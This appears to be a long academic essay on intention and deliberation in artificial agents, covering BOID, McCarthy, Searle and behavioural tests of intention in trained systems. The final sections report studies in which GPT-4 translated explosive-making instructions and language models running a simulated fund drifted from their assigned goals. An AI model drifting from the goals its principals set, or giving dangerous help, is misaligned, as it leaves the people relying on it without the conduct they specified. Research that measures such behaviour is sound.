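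3. *Comparing chains.* It rejects a chain if one of the conditions contradicts its strict beliefs, which are those it holds in every extension of its beliefs alone. Both chains pass here. It ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so the chain that leads to helping wins.
4. *Revising intentions.* It adopts the intention to help if a child is drowning, and lowers the priority of its intention to meet the friend. It then generates its goals again.

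The definitions contain a slip in step 4. The overridden intention gets the number 0, and a *higher* number marks a more important value, but in step 1 the agent applies the rule with the *lowest* number first. If the other numbers are positive, the agent would apply its intention to go to lunch first, although Pandžić and colleagues clearly mean it to come last.

BOID* deals better with the decaf example, in which wanting decaf led an agent to believe that some was available. The agent now has a rule that to have decaf, it needs decaf to be available. From this rule it forms a conditional intention to have decaf if there is any, without concluding whether there is. If it believes there is none, it intends not to have decaf.

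The designer still ranks the values, and the agent type that Pandžić and colleagues use throughout still puts every desire below every obligation. The agent prefers the child to the lunch because it ranks lives above promises, but BOID* gives it no reason for that ranking. BOID* also leaves the weekend conflict unsettled if the man visits his mother-in-law for the sake of his family, goes to the conference for the sake of his work, and has not ranked the two values. Neither chain then defeats the other. By the definitions, he adopts an intention to make the visit and keeps his intention to attend the conference, so he has two extensions again the next time he generates his goals.

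His existing plan does not break the tie either, because a prior intention has no weight of its own when a BOID* agent deliberates. Pandžić and colleagues note that they agree here with philosophers such as John Broome that intentions alone are not reasons when one rethinks one's goals. This makes BOID* less suitable for someone who, like Bratman, wants intentions to resist reconsideration.

Pandžić and colleagues give definitions and worked examples but do not test the architecture in a changing environment. They plan to replace fixed priorities with rules about rules, such as one that makes obligations more important than desires in some situations. In *Contextual Deliberation of Cognitive Agents in Defeasible Logic*, Dastani, Governatori and colleagues had already been interested in agents that deliberate about which of their rules to prefer.

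### Concluding nothing instead of choosing

The deontic action programs of Eiter and colleagues handle conflicts that the agent's priorities do not settle differently from BOID. Their rules state which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the agent always obeys them. According to Broersen and colleagues, such a program may select no action, whereas BOID always gives an answer. Such programs also cannot represent an agent that breaks one obligation to meet another, as Al must.

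Defeasible logic, which Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo have applied to agents, is a closer rival to BOID because it also uses rules with exceptions. In its standard form, a conclusion follows only if an applicable rule supports it and a stronger rule overrides each applicable rule for the opposite. The designer ranks individual rules, so a trivial obligation need not override a serious desire. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues (2005) added graded preferences, which let an agent rank acceptable outcomes, and asked how to use them to detect and resolve conflicts.

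When two conflicting rules are unranked, defeasible logic supports neither conclusion. This leaves a single set of conclusions, so the agent needs no method for selecting an extension. Drawing neither conclusion is sensible for beliefs, since someone with equally good evidence that a light is on and that it is off should not believe either. It works less well for the man with the mother-in-law, who would adopt neither goal and stay at home, missing the conference and breaking his obligation.

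The two approaches also differ on conclusions that several extensions share. In an example that Broersen adapts from the philosopher John Horty, one group of economists predicts inflation and another predicts deflation, and either would probably lead to a downturn. BOID produces two extensions, and both contain the downturn. But each group's prediction undermines the other's, so it is doubtful whether one should expect a downturn on this evidence. Broersen compares this with someone who wants to study in Amsterdam but also in Utrecht, when houses are hard to find in both cities. Here the shared conclusion seems justified, because she will have trouble finding a house whichever city she chooses.

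An agent that accepts whatever all its extensions share correctly predicts the trouble with housing but wrongly expects the downturn. Standard defeasible logic does not yield the downturn, but it also misses the trouble with housing because it supports neither city. Broersen suspects that the two cases differ in *direction of fit*, since a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. BOID* builds this distinction into its rules but still has the problem. Its strict beliefs are those that every belief extension contains, so the agent would strictly believe in the downturn and reject any goal that required the economy to keep growing.

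## What it takes for an artificial agent to act deliberately

Acting deliberately can mean acting on purpose or acting after weighing alternatives. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road acts deliberately in the first sense, although she has no time to consider anything else. A committee that compares four bids before awarding a contract acts deliberately in the second sense. Neither sense implies the other. Chisholm's nephew may have spent weeks weighing whether to kill his uncle, but he still ran him over by accident.

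Cohen and Levesque's theory mainly concerns the first sense, and BOID the second. Each can supply conditions to check a machine against.

### Acting on purpose

Cohen and Levesque define intending to do something, not doing it intentionally. But their definition implies what must happen for an agent to fulfil an intention. The delivery robot rings the bell of Room 12 on purpose if it meets four conditions:

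1. *Choice.* It rings the bell in every future it has chosen, and it believes those futures are possible.
2. *Commitment.* It keeps that choice until it believes that it has rung the bell or never will, or that its reason for ringing no longer holds.
3. *Belief.* It believes that it is about to ring the bell.
4. *Match.* It gets the result in a way that its choice left open, unlike the nephew.

The driver meets all four. Her commitment lasts perhaps half a second, from choosing to brake until she feels the car slow down, but the definition sets no minimum.

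### Weighing alternatives

BOID's designers do not define deliberation, but their procedure suggests three further conditions:

5. *Motives.* The agent represents motives that can conflict, so that it has something to decide.
6. *Consequences.* It works out what each option would lead to, including which of its other motives it would have to give up.
7. *Selection.* It selects one set of goals because of what it has worked out.

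The word "because" is an addition. Without it, an agent could calculate every extension, pick one at random and still count as having weighed its options. Random selection is the first of the six methods that Broersen and colleagues list.

### A thermostat, a replanner and a BOID agent

The thermostat is a famous example in this debate. John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

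The second system, the replanner, is a delivery robot that keeps no plans. At every step it lists its possible actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and takes the action with the best score. The third is a BIOD agent, which ranks beliefs first, then intentions, then obligations, then desires, and builds a single extension.

| Condition | Thermostat | Replanner | BIOD agent |
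|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice | yes, if it has a goal | yes | yes |
| 2. Commitment | depends on which beliefs one ascribes | for one step; beyond that, not guaranteed | depends on how it updates its intentions |
| 3. Belief | no | yes, about its next step | only if the designer adds it |
| 4. Match | trivially | yes | yes, if its plan works as expected |
| 5. Motives | no | depends on how it calculates scores | yes |
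| 6. Consequences | no | yes, for every option | only for what it accepts |
| 7. Selection | no | yes | by rank alone |

The thermostat does surprisingly well on commitment. In a cold room it calls for heat until it "believes" that the room is OK, and it can't lose interest or switch to another goal. It keeps calling for heat even if someone cuts the wires to the furnace. McCarthy would still say that such a thermostat knows the room is too cold, because describing it that way helps whoever has to repair it.

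Suppose someone turns the dial down instead. With McCarthy's three beliefs, the thermostat now believes that the room is OK, so it has dropped its goal for an acceptable reason. But McCarthy also considers ascribing one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he is not sure which ascription is better. Under the second ascription, turning the dial changes the same thermostat's goal, so it was not committed to the old temperature.

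The thermostat fails the third condition. McCarthy ascribes no belief to it even about whether the heat is on, so it has no belief about what it is about to do. A designer could add a component that registers each signal just before the thermostat sends it. But McCarthy prefers the ascription with the fewest beliefs that accounts for a machine's behavior and internal changes. If the new component has no effect on anything else, there is little reason to call its state a belief, or to say that the thermostat heats the room on purpose.

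Commitment is the difficult condition for the replanner. It chooses to roll forward, rolls forward and detects that it has done so, which is enough for a single step. But a delivery takes many steps, and if a cleaning job comes in with a better score, the replanner switches to cleaning. If no such job comes in, delivering the parcel may keep getting the best score all morning, and the replanner then satisfies Cohen and Levesque's definition. Someone who thinks commitment requires a state that *would* have withstood the cleaning job will say that the replanner was never committed.

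The replanner is much better at weighing alternatives. It predicts the results of every option and, unlike BOID's ranking, can add up small considerations. It represents conflicting motives only if its program stores separate values for delivering parcels, cleaning and saving its battery. One can then see what it gives up when it chooses, which isn't possible if its designer has combined the values into one number in advance.

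The BIOD agent follows its intentions even when they conflict with its obligations and desires, but it is committed to them only if the update at the end of each pass does not delete them for the wrong reasons. It also doesn't have to know what it is doing. Broersen lists self-knowledge among the things BOID does not model. Suppose the agent intends to ring a bell, and its arm hits the button by accident. On the next pass, "the bell has rung" is among its observations. Its intention rule no longer applies, because the rule's conclusion is already in the extension, so the agent treats the accident as a success.

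This version of BOID also doesn't really compare options. Broersen calls the procedure "greedy" because the agent always applies the highest-ranked applicable rule. The agent works out only the consequences of the motives it accepts. The version with several extensions also works out the consequences of alternative motives, but only when rules are tied in rank.

### Changing the intention to see what happens

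McCarthy calls a machine's output a *deliberate action* if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this definition, one has to know what stays the same when the intentions change.

McCarthy's answer uses a theory that divides the machine into separate parts. Suppose an output is u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all now 1, then "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory, because x changes while y and z stay fixed. In the world, changing x might also change y. He compares this with two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. They can settle the question with a film because they accept the same theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a whole alternative world.

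BOID suits this definition because it stores each rule separately, so one can change only an intention and run the program again. But deleting the intention is the wrong test of whether an action is deliberate. Suppose an agent intends to visit his mother-in-law and is also obliged to. Without the intention he would visit her anyway, but his visit could still be deliberate.

Reversing the intention is a better test of whether an agent acted deliberately. McCarthy defines a free action similarly, by changing the machine's belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" and checking whether it still does X. A BIOD agent, which ranks intentions above obligations, stays away if given an intention not to visit, so its original visit was deliberate. An agent that ranks obligations above intentions visits either way. Whether its visit was deliberate depends on whether "its intentions" are the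 rules it started with or the goals it finally selected, since changing the selected goals would change what it did.

The thermostat's output also depends on its goal, so if having a goal is enough for having an intention, the thermostat heats the room deliberately by this definition. But McCarthy requires more than a goal. He is tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise, and he proposes making this one axiom in a fuller account. Even as an axiom, this is too generous, because a man trying to give up smoking may believe that he will smoke tonight and that he could refrain, without intending to smoke. McCarthy mentions that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted an intention to include a commitment to do the thing one way or another, which Cohen and Levesque later included in their theory.

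### Specifications and ascriptions

Under all these definitions, whether a machine acts deliberately depends partly on which of its states count as beliefs, goals and intentions. Designers arguably don't need to settle that, because Cohen and Levesque offer their principles partly as specifications for artificial agents, and a designer can judge a specification by the behavior it guarantees.

Levesque and colleagues apply the theory of intention to teams. Suppose driver A is leading driver B, who doesn't know the way home, and each knows that the other intends to do their part. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up his intention, but nothing in that intention requires him to tell B before driving off. Even if neither gives up, B may see A make an unexpected turn and conclude that A has. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment, in which an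 agent who privately learns that the shared goal has been achieved or is impossible becomes committed to letting the other know. If a designer builds two robots to meet this definition, they will signal to each other when they drive in convoy, whether or not they have minds.

McCarthy thinks that ascribing a belief or intention to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, if a shared computer won't run a user's program, he might suppose the system believes that he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses without knowing much about how the system works inside. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may need such descriptions, because fully simulating the program and its surroundings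 could be far too slow.

In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) also argues for treating mental qualities one at a time, rather than first defining a mind and then checking which machines have one. If the definition included most human qualities, all present machines would fail to meet it, and we would learn nothing about how they differ. His approach suits the table above, where the replanner and the BIOD agent each have something the other lacks.

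The philosopher Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he argued that we can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has certain beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. He called the last approach the intentional stance, and later argued that any system whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really does have beliefs. McCarthy, by contrast, wants definitions based on a machine's internal state, because a mental state may have no effect on behavior, as when he thinks someone is thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

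On a quiet morning, the description "it intends to deliver the parcel" predicts the replanner's movements perfectly. Yet the replanner keeps nothing from one step to the next except its beliefs and its way of scoring results. The prediction fails only when a better job comes in, so someone who has watched the replanner only on quiet mornings will be too confident about what it will do.

### What if the programmer had called it G0034?

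In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott warned that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may convince himself and others that the program understands something. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed the program understood anything. Likewise, calling a data structure "intention" does not show that the program intends anything.

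A *functionalist*, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, can accept the challenge by looking for Bratman's roles after the renaming. If the agent looks for ways to carry out what is in G0034, rejects options that conflict with it, and tries again after a failure, then G0034 holds intentions. In IRMA, one could identify the store of intentions without its name, because the filter compares every new option with it.

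BOID does less well in this test. Its calculation uses the number of each rule, not whether the rule is an obligation or a desire, so the designers' distinction between motives from outside the agent and motives from inside it has no effect. If a BIOD agent's obligations and desires swap labels but keep their numbers, the agent builds the same extensions as before, even though its labels now make it a BIDO agent, which is selfish instead of social.

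Intentions are easier to identify under the new names if the program turns the goals it selects on one pass into the intentions for the next. Intentions are then the only motives that come from the agent's own earlier choices. Without this step, the intention rules differ from the other two groups of rules only in name and number.

### Searle's objection

John Searle would not accept any of this as evidence that a program has intentions. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listing the same three as in the 1979 paper. Searle tells the story as a joke about exaggerated claims for computers. The story doesn't answer McCarthy's argument, since McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. He also says we need not credit the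 thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold".

Searle presents the Chinese room argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside the room that he understands their questions. He doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. To adapt the argument to intention, suppose a woman carries out BOID's calculation with pencil and paper, and the agent's rules are written in a language she can't read. She finishes with a sentence that means "go to the conference", but she doesn't intend to go.

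A functionalist can reply that she is only one component, and that the intention belongs to the whole agent, including its rules, its planner and whatever carries out the plan. Searle answered this kind of reply by supposing that the man memorises all the rules. The whole system is then inside him, but he still understands no Chinese. The functionalist has to say that the man's head contains a second agent whose states are not his own, and many people find that hard to believe.

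Connecting the program to a body helps more with intention than with understanding Chinese, because an intention is supposed to make something happen. A robot's internal state can make it take a parcel to Room 12 and try the ramp when the lift fails. Searle would reply that signals from cameras are only more symbols. The disagreement is therefore about what makes an internal state about a parcel, which BOID does not address. One of the assumptions Broersen lists for BOID is that statements can "somehow" get their meaning from the agent's environment. Someone who rejects this assumption can still use BOID to build a robot, but will say that any intention the robot carries out belongs to its designer or user.

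### Does the designer make the decision?

A simpler objection to calling a BOID agent deliberate is that it only follows a priority order that its designer chose and that it can't change.

But the designer chose only the ranking, and may know nothing about a particular action, such as a BDIO agent going to the conference because the travel agents have sold out of holidays. And people can act deliberately while following someone else's priorities. A nurse in an emergency department may use the hospital's ranking of symptoms to decide whom to treat first. She had no part in writing the ranking, but she still compares the patients and treats one of them on purpose.

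Unlike a BOID agent, the nurse can also decide that the ranking is wrong in a particular case. Pandžić and colleagues make the related criticism that the original BOID's rules suit only *reactive* behavior, which an observation triggers. In BOID*, an agent that wants dinner works out that it needs to buy pasta and should therefore go to the supermarket. This reasoning provides an answer to the question "why?" about its intention to go there.

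This explains the trip by its purpose, but every chain of such explanations ends in a value or desire that the agent simply has. If getting basic priorities from outside disqualified an agent, it would disqualify people too, since nobody chooses all their values from scratch. So the objection shows that BOID agents don't deliberate about their own priorities, but not that they never act deliberately. A designer who wanted them to deliberate about their priorities would have to give them some way to criticise a ranking.

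### Broersen's second thoughts

In 2020, two decades after helping to design BOID, Broersen suggested changes that affect both senses of "deliberately". One concerns the example of the patient who *intends* to go to the dentist and expects pain. In Broersen's version, the patient merely *wants* to go, because the dentist has bought a Tesla and he would like to see it. BOID still puts both the visit and the pain in the extension, but the patient has not decided to go, so he shouldn't yet believe that he will be in pain.

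To weigh an option, an agent must be able to suppose that it takes the option without concluding that it will. The version of BOID with several extensions could treat each extension as a supposition until it selects one. The single-extension version has no such stage, so it accepts everything it considers accepting.

Broersen wants to give each statement in an extension a direction of fit, which would distinguish the expected pain from the intended visit. He cites Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that we can't be mistaken about our intentions, because of their direction of fit. Cohen and Levesque's agents can be mistaken about theirs, so if Anscombe is right, this is another reason to separate having an intention from keeping it.

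He also suggests giving each statement a *level of control*, depending on the agent's powers, opportunities and know-how. This would stop a robot from intending the sun to rise, and it could express the principle that "ought" implies "can". A designer would have to apply that principle carefully, because if a program deleted Al's duty to warn Bob on the grounds that Al couldn't reach him, and did so before Al compared his options, Al would no longer see what was wrong with dropping Bob's task.

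A final worry is David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Broersen asks whether a BOID agent does this when it takes in observations and produces goals. It doesn't, because it also needs an obligation rule, such as "if a child is drowning, help". McCarthy similarly says that any theory for judging a machine's actions needs at least one moral axiom that is not a statement of physical fact. Broersen concludes that the real moral source in BOID is the programmer who wrote the rules.

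He considers two alternatives. An agent could learn its obligations from examples, but he thinks this leads to moral relativism. It could instead have an extra component with general principles such as fairness and tolerance, so that nobody has to write a rule for every situation. Someone would still have to choose the principles and define them precisely enough for a program to apply.

### Consciousness and responsibility

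None of the seven conditions mentions experience. The third requires the agent to believe that it is about to act, which it can do just by having certain information about itself. McCarthy points out that operating systems often check every few minutes whether their own code has changed, which he considers related to a simple form of introspection. He also distinguishes several levels of self-consciousness, the highest of which requires an agent to apply words like "believes" and "wants" to itself. A robot could know its own next step without reaching that level, and reaching any of the levels would not show whether it feels anything. Broersen lists consciousness, emotion and understanding among the things that BOID does not model.

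Acting deliberately is different from being responsible. A three-year-old may take a biscuit on purpose, after checking who is watching, but we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. A driver who runs a red light because he isn't paying attention is responsible for it even though he didn't do it on purpose.

McCarthy thought that a machine whose actions we could judge morally would need beliefs about the welfare of others, and perhaps a place in some kind of society. He doubted that anyone should build such a machine, even once it became possible. No machine of his time had such beliefs, and he thought a machine could become arbitrarily good at solving problems without them. Broersen asks whether a machine we could judge morally would also need feelings to recognise them in others. If so, he suggests, we may be able to build agents that deal with legal questions but not ethical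 ones.

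## Tests for intention in the behaviour of trained systems

A BOID agent keeps its intentions in a list that its designer can read, but a trained system has no such list. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the system does something well, such as driving a simulated car or writing useful text, and none of those numbers is labelled as an intention. Someone who wants to know whether the system is committed to a goal has to infer it from the system's behaviour.

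Observation alone can't show commitment, because the replanner, which keeps no plans, behaves just like a committed robot until a better job comes in. A good test therefore has to change something, or work out what would have happened if something had changed.

### A push away from the goal

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, ran a test of this kind on people. Each participant used the arrow keys to guide a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to take as few steps as possible, with no mention of intention or commitment.

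For comparison, they ran a model that treats the game as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The model estimates the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the best one, with some random noise. When two actions are equally good, it takes each half the time. It keeps no record of which restaurant it was heading for, so it has desires but nothing that corresponds to an intention.

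The participants knew that a random drift would sometimes knock the figure onto a neighbouring square. In the last of ten rounds, Cheng and colleagues chose the drift. They waited until a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then put the figure one square in the opposite direction from where it had been before the move. If both restaurants had been eight steps away, the chosen one was now nine steps away and the other seven.

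Of the 50 people, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, compared with none of the 50 runs of the model. Chance drifts in the earlier rounds had a similar effect. When a drift left a player equally far from both restaurants, people kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the model in 26 of 52.

The 15 people who switched presumably believed neither that they had arrived nor that they never would, so under Cohen and Levesque's persistence condition they had no persistent goal. They might still have had a relativised commitment, with "this restaurant is at least as close as the other" as the reason, and the push made that reason false. Such a commitment lets an agent stop without requiring it to, so it also fits the 35 who carried on.

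A game modelled on Pac-Man gives a better idea of how firm such commitments are. Twenty people collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. Whenever a player reached one, a new dot appeared beside the leftover one. Players chose the leftover dot in 17% of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% when it was five steps farther away. They had apparently begun to plan for the second dot before reaching the first, as Bratman's account of partial plans would suggest. But they usually took the closer dot, and did so more often as the difference in distance grew. This looks more like Singh's version of commitment, in which an agent will spend only limited effort on a goal, than Cohen and Levesque's.

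### Giving up options

A program can pass the push test without anything as elaborate as an intention. It could pick a restaurant at random and never reconsider, or it could maximise utility with a penalty for replanning. If that penalty were equal to three steps, a detour of two steps would be the better choice. So the result distinguishes people from a maximiser that replans without penalty, but not from every maximiser.

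Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Players came to a crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally short, and the model showed no preference, but people who had taken four steps before the crossroads chose the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time. Cheng and colleagues compare them with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

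If people preferred the path with one destination because limited computation made them want less to think about, they should prefer it from the start. In an online version with 61 people, players took it 64% of the time after four steps, but only 34% when they met the crossroads immediately. They seem to have kept both destinations available until they had chosen one. When Cheng and colleagues moved the restaurants slightly, so that both paths led to both restaurants, the preferences disappeared.

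They suggest that people make their actions easy for others to read, even when nobody is watching. To measure this, they used a program that infers a player's destination from the moves so far:

```
P(goal | actions)  ∝  P(actions | goal) × P(goal)
```

Suppose the program starts with even odds on restaurants A and B, and a player would take a certain path with probability 0.9 if heading for A and 0.3 if heading for B. After seeing the player take that path, the program gives A a probability of 0.75. The program identified people's destinations sooner than it identified the model's. This fits the suggestion, although Cheng and colleagues did not design the study to test it.

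One could test a trained system on the same maps. If it behaved as people did, its earlier choices would be affecting its later ones in a way its rewards alone do not explain. That would be evidence of commitment, but Cohen and Levesque also require an agent to have a belief about what it is about to do, and the system might not have one.

### How close to the best policy

After a self-driving car has hit someone, an investigator may want to know whether the car was trying to. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to measure the evidence, based on earlier work with several colleagues. He also uses a Markov decision process, and treats the car as a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The calculation compares three probabilities:

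```
P_max  =  chance of the outcome under the best policy for reaching it
P_min  =  chance of the outcome under the best policy for avoiding it
P_π    =  chance of the outcome under the agent's own policy, π

agency               σ  =  P_max − P_min
intention quotient   ρ  =  (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
```

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that does its best to avoid the outcome, to 1, for one that does its best to bring it about. If the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, as with a sunrise, agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

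For a series of moments, Cano Córdoba averages the agency and takes a weighted average of the quotients, with agency as the weight. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the outcome is that the parcel reaches Room 12:

| Moment | P_min | P_π | P_max | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the lift, which works | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The lift fails, leaving only the slippery ramp | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
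| A caretaker takes the parcel to carry it in | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A plain average of the quotients is 0.77. The weighted average is 0.71, because the last moment hardly counts:

```
(0.90 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1.00) / (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.05)  =  1.10 / 1.55  ≈  0.71
```

In his own experiment, Cano Córdoba requires an average agency of at least 0.5. If that requirement is met, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less is evidence against it. The robot's case is undecided by these thresholds because it had enough agency (0.52) but made too little effort at the ramp.

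In the experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. The car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In the original sequence of events, its intention quotient is 0.73, but its agency is only 0.18, which is too low for a verdict. The circumstances are therefore varied, for example by removing the truck or making the pedestrian less careful, and the variations in which the car still hits someone are kept. Adding 20 of these raises the quotient to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, which is enough to call the behaviour intentional.

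He also tests a cautious car, whose final quotient is 0.14, and a reckless one that ignores the pedestrian. The reckless car's quotient stays at 0.53 even with 100 sequences, so the test gives no verdict on that car. These results match how he programmed the cars, but he did not compare them with people's judgements. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings and a policy that fits it. For a car run by a neural network, an investigator would first have to work out such a policy from the network.

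### Commitment without beliefs

Cano Córdoba does not use Cohen and Levesque's logic, but he adapts their conditions for dropping a goal, with probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs. An agent is committed to an outcome over a series of moments if there is some moment k such that, at k and at every later moment:

```
if  P_max > δ_B  and  P_min < 1 − δ_B,  then  ρ ≥ δ_I
```

Here δ_B is small and δ_I is fairly large. In words, the quotient stays high from k onwards, except when the outcome has become almost impossible or almost certain.

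The definition is too easy to meet because k can be any moment, including the last. Once the outcome has happened, P_min is 1 and the condition is met automatically. Any car that ends up hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as committed to hitting him, even if it braked the whole time. One could prevent this by fixing k in advance, for instance at the first moment the car could affect the outcome.

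The probabilities also describe the world as it is, not as the agent believes it to be. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly concludes that builders have walled up Room 12, and turns back. Cohen and Levesque would count it as committed until then. But P_max is still high and the robot's quotient has dropped to almost zero, so it fails the new condition. Cano Córdoba gives the similar example of a car that reads "30" on speed signs as "80". It seems to speed on purpose, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. For this reason he claims to find only *evidence* of intentional behaviour.

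### Would another action have done as well?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a man called Bob who burns down his garage for the insurance money. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but that is not why he sets it. The loss of the car is a side effect, like the patient's pain at the dentist.

The intention quotient gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the fire destroys the car with probability 0.9, the car is safe if Bob does nothing, and he has no surer way to destroy it. Then P_π and P_max are both 0.9 and P_min is 0, so his quotient for destroying the car is 1. Adding sequences like those Cano Córdoba generates automatically would not help, because they must all end in the same outcome. A case in which Alice has parked elsewhere and Bob lights the fire anyway would be more revealing.

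Ward and colleagues use a different comparison. To test whether Bob intended an outcome, they imagine that it would also have happened if he had done something else. If the other action would then have been at least as good for him, he intended the outcome. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4.

| What Bob does | What would happen anyway | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
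| burns the garage | nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| leaves it alone | nothing | 0 |
| leaves it alone | he gets the money | 10 |
| leaves it alone | something destroys Alice's car | 0 |

He intended to get the money, because if he were going to get it anyway, he would do better not to burn the garage. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn the garage even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

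An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The general condition therefore applies to a set of outcomes, Y:

```
expected utility of π  ≤  expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have produced them
```

The agent follows the policy π, and π̂ is an alternative it could have followed. The set Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set meets the condition. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 4, so giving is worth 5. Keeping the money would be worth 3 if one benefit came anyway and 6 if two did. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which belongs to no minimal set. The full definition also excludes cases where the outcome would have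 happened regardless.

The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so it gives the right answer about Chisholm's nephew, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. It can also attribute intention to an agent that tries and fails. A robot that heads for the wrong door, believing it is the right one, has a quotient near 0, but under Ward and colleagues' definition it can still intend the delivery.

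They say that their definition also captures commitment, because it applies to a whole policy and a policy settles what the agent will do later. This is a much weaker commitment than Cohen and Levesque had in mind, since a policy can let the agent drop its goal for a better one, as in "Deliver the parcel unless a better job comes in".

### Fixing the outcome and watching

We can't directly observe a trained system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, in which the tester brings about the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally however its surroundings are changed, and that departs from its policy when an alternative is equally good. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

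One of their cases is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

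Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended the user to get help.

Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. This problem is general, because an experimenter can fix an outcome for a chatbot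 only by changing the text it reads, and the text may affect its behaviour for other reasons.

### Persistence and habit

The two behavioural tests treat opposite responses as signs of intention, staying on course in the restaurant game and changing course in CoinRun, because the experimenters made different changes. The push made the goal harder to reach, while the coin in front of the agent made the run unnecessary. Cohen and Levesque's definition covers both kinds of change, and comparing them helps to distinguish commitment from habit. The table assumes that each agent notices the change.

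| Change | Committed agent | Maximiser that always replans | Agent that repeats its usual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better option appears | carries on | switches | carries on |
| Someone else achieves the goal | stops | stops | carries on |
| The goal becomes impossible | stops | stops | carries on |

Persistence alone is weak evidence of commitment. In the Tileworld experiments, bold agents kept walking towards holes that had disappeared, because they had not yet checked.

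### Language models in charge of a fund

Habit is a serious possibility for language models, which learn to continue the patterns in their input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether such models keep a goal when something pulls them away from it. They put each model in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded shares for many simulated quarters. Some shares suited one goal and some the other, so the trades showed which goal the model was pursuing.

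They measured *goal drift* by comparing each run with one in which nothing disturbed the model:

```
φ  =  money invested in shares that serve the goal / money available to invest

drift through action  =  φ(undisturbed run) − φ(test run),  or 0 if this is negative
```

If the model invests 80% of its budget in the right shares when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2.

In one series of tests, the models received news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no direct instruction to change the goal. When the prompt merely stated the goal, drift across four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, removed nearly all the drift.

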